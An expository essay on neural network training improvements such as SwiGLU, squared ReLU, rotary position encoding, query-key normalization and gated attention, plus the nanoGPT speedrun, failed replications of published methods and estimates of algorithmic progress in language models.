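
Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the feed-forward branch. Instead of passing one weighted sum through an activation function, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, after applying the activation function to one of them. With Swish as the activation function, this gives SwiGLU:

output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

where ⊗ multiplies matching entries. If a unit's two sums are 2 and 3, Swish turns the 2 into 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If they are −2 and 3, the product is −0.72. The first sum therefore acts as a gate that controls how much of the second gets through.

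The extra matrix V would make the network larger, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, which kept the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. He trained each version to fill in missing stretches of text:

| Feed-forward branch | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.683 |
| Two sums multiplied, no activation function | 1.648 |
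| ReLU with a gate | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |
| GELU with a gate | 1.633 |

Changing the activation function alone did not lower the loss. Multiplying two sums lowered it even with no activation function, so most of the benefit came from the multiplication. The ReLU model's loss fell by 0.320 between step 65,536 and step 524,288, an eightfold increase in training. At that rate, SwiGLU's lead of 0.041 corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.3, or somewhat more if the loss curve had flattened by the end. A larger comparison in 2021, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, also found a lower loss with SwiGLU, 1.806 compared with 1.865 without it.

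Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of gating to "divine benevolence". Lyu, Xu and colleagues proposed one in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). When the gradients for two training examples are alike, an update for one disturbs the network's answer on the other, so they measured how much the gradients overlap. In a very wide two-layer network, gating multiplies this overlap by the similarity of the inputs, so a similarity of 0.2 reduces the overlap to a fifth of what it would be without gating.

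Less overlap evens out the speeds at which the network learns different patterns. The ratio of the fastest speed to the slowest is the condition number κ, and after t steps the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. This bound halves in 69 steps when κ = 100 and in 7 when κ = 10. The proof assumes random inputs and a network that stays close to its starting weights, so it only partly explains how a language model learns. But Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and a vision transformer each had a similar gap between training loss and loss on new data with or without gating, which fits the idea that gating mainly speeds up fitting.

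Gates are older than modern attention. The 1997 LSTM multiplied signals by learned gates, and Shazeer traces the gated layer without an activation function to a 2007 language model. A feed-forward network could have used SwiGLU decades earlier than it did.

### Squared ReLU and the search that found it

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) used an automated search to choose its changes to the transformer. The search started from copies of the transformer, made random edits to the basic operations that define one layer, and kept the versions that reached the lowest loss within a fixed computing budget. It tried about 25,000 candidates. Starting from the transformer was essential, because 78% of random programs the same length as the transformer's could not train for even five minutes.

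Two of the discovered changes explain most of the improvement. One adds a small convolution after each query, key and value, which mixes each token with the two before it. The other squares the ReLU:

output = max(0, z)²

Squared ReLU turns an input of 3 into 9 and an input of −3 into 0. A gated ReLU gives the same output when its two input weight matrices are equal. So et al. suggested that squaring captures the benefit of gating without the gated layer's third weight matrix, and squared ReLU did slightly better than SwiGLU in their tests.

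They compared Primer with T5, an established Google design, and with a strengthened version of T5 that already had RMSNorm and SwiGLU. All three models had about 537 million weights. The table gives the computing time each needed, in hours on Google's TPU chips:

| Target perplexity | Original T5 | Strengthened T5 | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

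The paper's headline figure, a 4.2-fold saving in compute, compares Primer with the original T5. Most of that saving was available without Primer, since the strengthened T5 already needed 3.4 times less compute than the original. Compared with the strengthened T5, Primer reduced compute by a factor of 1.2 at the easier target and 2 at the harder one.

These ratios are much larger than the roughly 1.3 for SwiGLU alone, partly because the models trained for so long. A model of fixed size improves more slowly as training goes on, so near the end of a long run even a small difference in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. Training the baseline for longer than necessary can therefore inflate the comparison, as So and colleagues warned, and they copied T5's published settings for that reason.

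At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of the compute to match a GELU transformer. Its average score over 27 language tasks was slightly higher, but it did clearly better on only 5 and worse on 1. Primer only equalled the strengthened transformer at filling in masked words with an encoder and a decoder. Squaring a ReLU requires neither attention nor an automated search, and researchers had studied such functions in other networks by 2016.

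### Rotary position encoding

Attention by itself ignores word order. The score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give each pair of words the same scores. The original transformer marked each token's position by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to its vector. Language usually depends on the distance between words rather than on their absolute positions, so the network had to learn to work out distances from these patterns.

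Rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds distance into the score. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, with R(a) for a rotation by the angle a, each pair contributes

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · (R((n − m)θ)k)

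*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) explains that with rotary embedding, the positions m and n of a query and key affect their attention score only through the difference n − m. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 0) and θ, the rotation per position, is 0.1 radians. At positions 5 and 3 the rotated vectors are 0.2 radians apart, so they contribute cos(0.2), or about 0.98, to the score. They contribute the same amount at positions 105 and 103.

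Each pair rotates at its own speed. In the standard version, pair j turns by θ = 10,000^(−2j/d) radians per token, counting from j = 0, where d is the number of values per head. With d = 128, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000, so the network can represent both short and long distances.

Rotary encoding brought modest gains in its first tests. According to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), the rotary model translated better than the original transformer and its training loss fell faster than BERT's, but it clearly beat BERT on only three of six language tasks. Rotary encoding also does not solve the problem of handling texts longer than those in training. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023) cites work that attributes this to large swings in the attention scores at unfamiliar distances.

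Rotary position embedding still became standard. *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025) calls it the mainstream choice and names Llama and Qwen as examples. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of vision and 3D models as well. It could not have come before attention, because it works on dot products between queries and keys, but the only other thing it required was the formula for rotating a point in a plane.

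### Query-key normalization and the z-loss

Two other changes prevent large training runs from failing. Nothing in the original design limits the size of queries and keys. If both grow tenfold during training, the attention scores grow a hundredfold. Scores of 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but scores of 100 and 0 give weights of about 1 and 10⁻⁴⁴. Small changes in the scores then have almost no effect on the weights, so almost no gradient passes back through the softmax.

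Query-key normalization applies a normalization layer to both vectors before the dot product:

score = LN(q) · LN(k)/√d

When queries and keys are normalized without learned scales, the attention score for vectors of d numbers cannot exceed √d, which is 11.3 when d is 128. Alex Henry and colleagues proposed a version of this normalization in 2020 for translation between languages with little training data, and reported an average gain of about 0.9 BLEU. It became important for stabilizing training in 2023, when Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained vision transformers with up to 22 billion weights. Models with around 8 billion weights had diverged after a few thousand steps because their attention scores grew too large, and the normalization fixed this.

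The z-loss deals with the scores at the other end of the network. A language model gives each possible next token a score zᵢ and converts it into a probability, e^(zᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the exponentials. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the scores from drifting upward until rounding errors disrupt training. The developers of PaLM, Google's language model of 2022 with 540 billion weights, added a small penalty:

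z-loss = 0.0001 × (log Z)²

If two tokens both score 0, log Z is 0.69 and the penalty is negligible. Raising both scores to 100 leaves each probability at one half but increases the penalty to about 1. The reported benefit was more stable training, not a better model for the same compute.

Query-key normalization makes sense only with attention, but the z-loss would suit any classifier with a softmax output, and those were common by 1990. Researchers with modest computers could have found both techniques, even though the failures they prevent seemed to require enormous models. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2023 that small transformers fail in the same two ways at high learning rates and that the same remedies work, so a need for large models doesn't explain the late discovery.

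### Gated attention

In 2025 Zihan Qiu and colleagues, many of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, applied gating to attention itself. After each head computes its average, they multiply the result by a gate that depends on the current token:

new output = attention output ⊗ sigmoid(xW)

The gate addresses a side effect of the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. The head therefore has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models often put much of it on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A gate close to zero lets the head contribute almost nothing.

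Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 variants on models with 1.7 billion weights and on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, with 15 billion. They trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, and their tests were far larger than those behind most of the earlier changes. In the larger models, adding a gate after the attention average lowered perplexity by more than 0.2 and raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about two points. The gate also made training more stable at high learning rates and largely removed the excess attention to the first token. The LSTM already used the same kind of gate, so only attention was missing before 2017. Another eight years passed before anyone tested the combination this thoroughly.

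### The nanoGPT speed competition

The nanoGPT speedrun, the competition that produced Muon, gives a fuller account of these changes than papers do, because every new record comes with its complete code. Papers include only the changes that someone chose to publish. Entrants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target matches the loss of Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. Entries in the main track may use about 124 million weights per token.

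In the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a language model as fast as possible, Karpathy's baseline took 45 minutes in 2024 (*NanoGPT Speedrun*). By September of that year, the competition's code needed 5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion (Ecosyste.ms, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The time had fallen to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, and Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds in June, about 35 times faster than the baseline. The winning code combines several techniques from this history, including squared ReLU and Muon.

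Most of this speed-up came from better training rather than from code that does the same training faster. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the study by Gundlach and colleagues, compared training times with the estimated number of arithmetic operations in each record. Training became roughly 30 times faster in total, and all but a factor of about 1.1 came from doing fewer operations. Changes to the network's design contributed most. The operation counts are estimates made with AI tools, but the gap is too large for moderate errors to reverse it.

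*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a closer view of one period in 2025, with rough estimates of what each change saved:

| Change | Type | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|
| Different batch sizes for different parts of the model | training technique | 4 |
| Attention span that changes during training | training technique | 4 |
| Training text aligned with the starts of documents | training technique | 3 |
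| Seven smaller changes | training technique | 8 |
| Faster attention code (FlashAttention 3) | faster code | 3 |
| Five smaller changes | faster code | 6 |

Training techniques saved 19 seconds and faster code saved 9. Code accounts for a larger share of the savings here than in the overall comparison, but 9 seconds is only a few percent of a run that then took more than two minutes. Faster code probably saved so little because Karpathy's baseline was already highly optimized. The gap between the best code and typical code was wider in earlier years.

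According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the changes from this period had appeared only in the competition's code. One reader commented that the competition had seemed exhausted after a fifteenfold improvement in about eight months, but evidently was not. The newer improvements are small, however. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students set the record of 81.2 seconds. After dozens of failed experiments, they saved 0.6 seconds by giving each attention head a learned gate.

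Some of the gains may apply only to this task. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that certain changes are unlikely to help larger models, and competing repeatedly on one fixed target favors tricks that suit it. Still, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that the methods sped up training almost as much for a model with 1.5 billion weights as for one with 124 million.

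AI systems now take part too. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turned 19 of the records into a test of whether AI agents could reproduce them. By April 2026, METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, had counted four recent records credited to agents. The following month, two agents beat the human record in a separate track that allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they cut training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930, after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU hours.

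## Published improvements that failed to replicate or transfer

The techniques described so far held up, but they are a small fraction of the improvements that were published. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) listed more than a hundred optimizers for deep learning, most of which had been tested only by the people who proposed them. When other researchers compared published methods under equal conditions, much of the reported advantage usually disappeared.

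### Network designs

By 2017 several newer recurrent networks had reported better results than the LSTM on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested two of them. One was the recurrent highway network, and the other was a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. They gave each design the same number of weights and let a program tune its learning rate, its measures against overfitting and a few other settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. These are perplexities on new text for networks with 24 to 28 million weights (lower is better):

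| Design | Penn Treebank, as published earlier | Penn Treebank, tuned | Wikitext-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Design found by search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. It also mattered more than the choice of design, since an LSTM with settings tuned for Penn Treebank scored only 76.3 on Wikitext-2. Melis and his co-authors could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that earlier researchers had tuned the highway network more thoroughly than the LSTM. On a third data set, the two designs tied. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported that a well-tuned plain LSTM beat more complex designs.

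Transformers went through a similar test in 2021. The Google team behind *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* put dozens of published changes into one codebase and trained each with the same settings, in models of mostly about 223 million weights. The table gives the average loss of five runs after an eighth of the training:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
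| None | 2.182 |
| SwiGLU | 2.127 |
| RMSNorm | 2.167 |
| GELU | 2.179 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 2.220 |
| Fixup starting weights | 2.382 |
| Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly | 2.406 |

Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Fixup, which had worked well in residual image networks, made this transformer much worse. Most of the changes that helped were small (such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm), added weights or computation, or came from inventors who had used the same codebase. Programming errors are unlikely to explain the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

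Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. Their baseline had 1.2 billion weights and already used SwiGLU, RMSNorm and rotary position encoding. They trained every version on 23 billion tokens with identical settings and measured its average accuracy on 12 language tests. Three baseline runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

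Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. After Zhao and his colleagues corrected for this, only two improvements remained significant. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves the feed-forward branch's normalization back to after the addition, gained 0.7. In models with 3 billion parameters, Softpick still helped, but training with HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds.

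Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid was one of the worst failures. It lowered the average score by 16 points but raised the loss by only 2.4%, so the failure would have been easy to miss from the loss alone.

### Optimizers and faster training

Schmidt and colleagues compared 15 popular optimizers on eight fairly small problems, using four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets that ranged from no tuning to 75 trials. The comparison took 53,760 training runs. No optimizer was best on every problem, and Adam remained competitive with newer optimizers. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one. The differences between optimizers were often no larger than those from retuning one optimizer or changing its random seed, and Schmidt and colleagues warned that the field was "in danger of being drowned by noise". None of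 their problems involved transformers or ImageNet.

*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training with six methods proposed for training language models faster. Each had 6, 12 or 24 hours of computing time on one GPU. Layer stacking trains a shallow network and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, while layer dropping skips random layers. Selective backprop and RHO loss select the most useful training examples. Lion and Sophia are optimizers meant to replace Adam.

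None of the methods improved performance on language tasks after 24 hours of training. Layer stacking helped in shorter runs. With the T5 model, it scored 38.9 after 6 hours, compared with 34.2 for ordinary training, but after 24 hours it still scored 38.9, while ordinary training reached 39.5. Choosing which examples to train on did not help on language tasks, even when Kaddour and his colleagues didn't count the time spent choosing them toward the limit.

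*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of optimizers for language models. Papers on newer optimizers had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and his colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For the smaller models, they adjusted one setting at a time for each optimizer until no further change helped, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest. They then estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each alternative.

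No alternative to AdamW was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, which orthogonalizes its updates, fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times in the largest. These speedups are measured only in training tokens, and Muon and similar optimizers also take up to 10% longer per step, which could cancel most of a 1.1-times speedup. On language tests, the largest model averaged 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

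### How false gains arise

A badly chosen learning rate for the old method can by itself make a new method look much faster. Suppose a proposed optimizer is plain gradient descent with every step doubled. Both methods minimize the loss ½w², starting at w = 1 and stopping when w is at most 0.1. At a shared learning rate of 0.001, the old method multiplies w by 0.999 at each step and needs about 2,300 steps. The new one multiplies it by 0.998 and needs about 1,150, so it appears to be twice as fast. But if each method uses its own best learning rate, 1 for the old and 0.5 for the new, both finish in one step.

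Several papers claimed twofold speedups over the AdamW optimizer, but their AdamW baselines used settings from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that changing only this rate made AdamW up to twice as fast in a model with about 100 million weights. In their own model with 130 million weights, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times as high. A new optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast if only the new one had been tuned. Using the same settings for both would not make the comparison fair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

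Another false gain comes from measuring the baseline before its learning rate has decayed. Suppose ordinary training takes 24 hours, and a method that skips some layers completes the same number of steps in 18 hours and reaches the same loss, an apparent speedup of 1.33 times. After 18 hours, a baseline with a linear schedule still has a quarter of its peak learning rate, so its loss includes noise that the last six hours would remove. A baseline scheduled for 18 hours would have decayed to zero by then and might have matched the new method. Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several of the papers whose methods they tested. Wen and colleagues also saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during decay, so a comparison partway through can pick the wrong winner.

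A gain can also depend on a detail of one codebase. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned the learning rate of AdamW, the optimizer they compared it with, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. When Wen and his colleagues fully shuffled the text, they found no significant speedup from Sophia in models with fewer than 500 million weights.

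Some gains are real but shrink in longer runs or larger models. A method that saves three hours at the start of training doubles the speed of a six-hour run but makes a 24-hour run only 1.14 times as fast. The results for layer stacking fit this pattern.

Finally, a gain may come from luck. When Melis and colleagues retrained the same networks with different seeds, perplexity varied by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. They concluded that only a difference of about 1 was reliable. Many papers report a single run. Trying many changes makes the problem worse. If a researcher tests ten useless changes once each, and scores vary as much as they did in Zhao and colleagues' baseline runs, the best of the ten will on average score 0.3 points above the baseline's true average. A paper that reports only this change will seem to show an improvement.

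### What controlled tests can miss

Comparisons with identical settings can also be unfair to new methods, because researchers usually chose those settings to suit the standard design. The Google team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer to see how much this mattered. Only two improved on the first result, but the best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, more than half the way to the ordinary transformer's 2.182. A method that started closer to the baseline might have beaten it after tuning.

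Zhao and his colleagues did not tune the methods individually, and some of their negative results are hard to interpret. Hyper-connections lowered the average score by 2 points, but the researchers' code supported only a simplified version without full mixing of streams. Attention Residuals lowered it by 6 points, whereas the AliceAI developers had reported a small improvement in larger models. Differences in settings or implementation may explain part of this disagreement.

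Their strict statistical threshold probably also rejected some useful changes. They trained seven of the more promising changes to completion at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them, which combined query-key normalization with a GELU gate, had scored within noise of the baseline at 1.2 billion weights. All seven were compared with one baseline run, so an unlucky run would make every change look better. But if scores vary as little as they did in the smaller models, bad luck is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

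Someone who tested only shallow networks would reasonably have dismissed some of the most important techniques in this history. In their original tests, residual connections and the factor of 2 in He initialization hardly changed the error of the shallowest networks but helped deeper ones.

It is unclear whether Muon beats AdamW in large models. Wen and his colleagues fitted curves to 16 training runs and predicted that a model with 7 billion weights would do slightly worse with Muon than with AdamW. This is weak evidence, because the runs used models of at most 1.2 billion weights. Moonshot trained its much larger Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, but this was not a controlled comparison with AdamW.

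Even careful comparisons of optimizers can disagree. Semenov and colleagues found that two variants of Adam beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues, working at about the same time, found the opposite. Wen's team attributes the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov's team did most of its tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000.

### Recognising a true improvement

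False claims make true ones harder to recognise. Suppose researchers try 100 changes, of which 10 really help. They publish those 10, along with 40 others that only seemed to help because of weak baselines or lucky runs. Only one in five of the published changes is then a real improvement. Zhao and colleagues' runs with 1.2 billion weights each took about 16 hours on eight AI chips, so testing all 50 changes with three seeds each would occupy the same machine for about 100 days. Researchers are often better off keeping the standard method and waiting for others to test the new one.

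Unreliable published results are a particular problem for simple changes with modest benefits. SwiGLU was published with evidence of a slightly lower loss and no explanation of why it worked, as were many changes that later failed to replicate or transfer. A real but small improvement can therefore be published years before anyone has good reason to choose it over its competitors.

A technique that makes an untrainable network trainable is much easier to recognise than one that gives a small improvement, because better tuning or a lucky seed rarely produces such a clear difference. But the difference only appears when someone tries the technique on a network deep enough to fail without it. Before 2010, most researchers trained shallow networks, where the benefit of some of these techniques may have been too small to distinguish from noise.

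## How much each technique was worth

A 2022 experiment suggests that researchers in the 1980s would have gained little from most of these techniques. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 zip-code network, then updated it step by step with later methods.

### Updating a network from 1989

The network had four layers and 9,760 weights. LeCun's team had trained it on 7,291 images of digits, each 16 × 16 pixels, and tested it on another 2,007. Those images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size and drew the same number of them. His copy made 82 test errors and the original had made 102, so the rerun is close but not exact. He kept each change when he made the next:

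| Change | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, with a falling learning rate | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, and ReLU instead of tanh | 80 | 32 |

The original loss was the squared difference between the network's output and a target for each digit. The modern one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right digit. With cross-entropy, the network fitted every training image but did no better on new ones, so overfitting had become the main problem. Shifting the images and adding dropout both reduce overfitting. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, here a quarter of those entering the largest layer.

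These two remedies account for most of the improvement. Karpathy found that changing tanh to ReLU in the original network gave no substantial gain, and he credited dropout with most of the last step. AdamW may have helped, but it also added a little weight decay. Chance can shift a count of about 80 errors by roughly 9 either way, so the first two steps are hard to tell from chance, but the fall from 72 to 32 is too large to explain that way.

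More data also helped. The 1989 network made 54 errors when Karpathy trained it on 50,000 images, about seven times as many as before, and changed nothing else except the number of passes. When he also added all the modern techniques, it made 24 errors.

The updated network took almost four times as long to train, which in 1989 would have meant nearly 12 days instead of three. A compute-equivalent gain doesn't describe this result well, because the old method would probably never have reached 32 errors on the same images. Karpathy found that extra passes with the old method brought little improvement.

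He did not try residual connections or batch normalization because he considered them relevant only to much larger networks. In a four-layer network, the gradient is multiplied by too few factors to vanish, so those techniques have little to fix. He concluded that someone sent back to 1989 would have needed a bigger computer to improve the network much further.

### Image classifiers after AlexNet

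Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet (79.1% with five guesses per image) fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

The savings came partly from fewer passes through the data and partly from less computation per pass. GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much computation, so total computation fell by only a factor of 4.3. EfficientNet-B0 needed 22 times fewer passes and half the computation for each, a 44-fold reduction overall. Hernandez and Brown credit this gain to batch normalization and residual connections, along with sparser networks, automated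 design and better scaling.

Hernandez and Brown's work also shows how much a measured gain depends on the target. Under the usual step-decay schedule, many networks matched AlexNet's accuracy after exactly 31 passes through the training data, just after the first drop in the learning rate. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured saving by another factor of 2 to 4. But the smoother schedule made no meaningful difference to final accuracy, so if they had used that as the target, the gain from smoothing would have been close to a factor of 1.

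The 44-fold gain also depends on how long AlexNet trained. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped then, the gain would have been about 30-fold.

### Swapping the parts of a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues measured individual techniques in a transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one part at a time with an older version, tried several learning rates for each, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

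| Newer part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before the branch | Normalization after the addition | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues chose a loss of 5.3 because it was the lowest that every version could reach. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, while the target in the nanoGPT speedrun corresponds to about 27, so these figures apply to a very early stage of learning. The researchers also trained only on texts 128 tokens long, and they expect the value of rotary encoding to depend on text length.

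They then reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule all at once to make a "retro" transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference with a car analogy, in which a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Suppose two parts together double a network's efficiency, but neither helps without the other. Removing either one loses the whole factor of 2, so multiplying the two results suggests a combined factor of 4, although removing both loses only a factor of 2.

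Some of the gap comes from how the gains were measured. The 1.33 comes from comparing curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. Comparing individual runs for the combined change as well gives 2.7, much nearer to the predicted 3.55. The parts probably do depend on one another, though perhaps less than they appear to from the fitted curves. On either measure, the four changes together saved less than a factor of 3.

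### The 22,000-fold estimate

Anson Ho and colleagues had arrived at a far larger figure for language models as a whole. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/N′^α + B/D′^β

N′ is the effective number of weights and D′ the effective amount of training text. Each is the actual amount times a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, so a newer model behaves like an older one that was larger and was trained on more text. Training compute is proportional to weights times text, so if N′ and D′ each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

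Their estimate was close to that, at 8.4 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total over the period at about 22,000.

In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100 of this. Everything that separates their modern transformer from an LSTM gave a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76. They argue that most of the remainder comes from improvements that are scale-dependent, and extrapolated their results to the compute of large models in 2023:

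| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Changes whose value does not grow with compute | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The second row refers to the 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. A factor of 3,360 is 11.7 doublings, and the first two rows account for 10.4 of them, or 88%.

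This total is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's rates of improvement by 25% can put it anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho objected that an earlier version of the calculation involved "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He was just as critical of his own estimate, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold progress per year.

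Scale dependence also means that such an estimate can rise without any new invention. If everyone had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger transformers, the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

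The techniques of 2010 to 2017 may have been worth more than the small share of the total that these experiments suggest. Except for the optimizer test, the experiments compare newer versions of a technique with older ones, not with leaving the technique out. The retro transformer already had residual connections, layer normalization, AdamW and warmup, so the factor of 352 includes their contribution without showing it separately. The LSTM also had AdamW, warmup, a cosine schedule and orthogonal starting weights, so whatever these were worth to both designs cancels out.

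### Model recipes, data and the cost of GPT-2

Better data may matter more than better training methods. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a comparison of seven model recipes and seven collections of text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe covered the network's design, optimizer, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. They trained models on the combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy language tests.

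At 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7, and moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12. Multiplying these gives 44, but the reported joint gain of 1.57-fold per year comes to only about 15 over six years. As with the small transformer, multiplying separate gains overstates the total.

The runs were small, and some parts of the later recipes, such as query-key normalization, mainly help larger models. Small models may also benefit more from carefully filtered text, because they have less capacity to spare. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 could therefore be quite different for a leading model.

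The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold per year, which reflects all these sources of progress plus cheaper hardware. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy's open-source project nanochat scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100 chips, which cost $73.

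Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a guess at how the 600 breaks down:

| Source | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

He chose factors that multiply to 600 and seemed plausible to him, and he says he has no experience training language models. One commenter questioned the factor for better code, since large training runs ran at 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and mostly 38% to 55% in later years. The high value for data has some support, since a change of training text in March 2026 cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

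Entrants in the nanoGPT speedrun cut training time 31-fold with the target and the source of text held fixed, which seems to contradict these modest figures for training methods. METR classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0 and new ones by 1.6.

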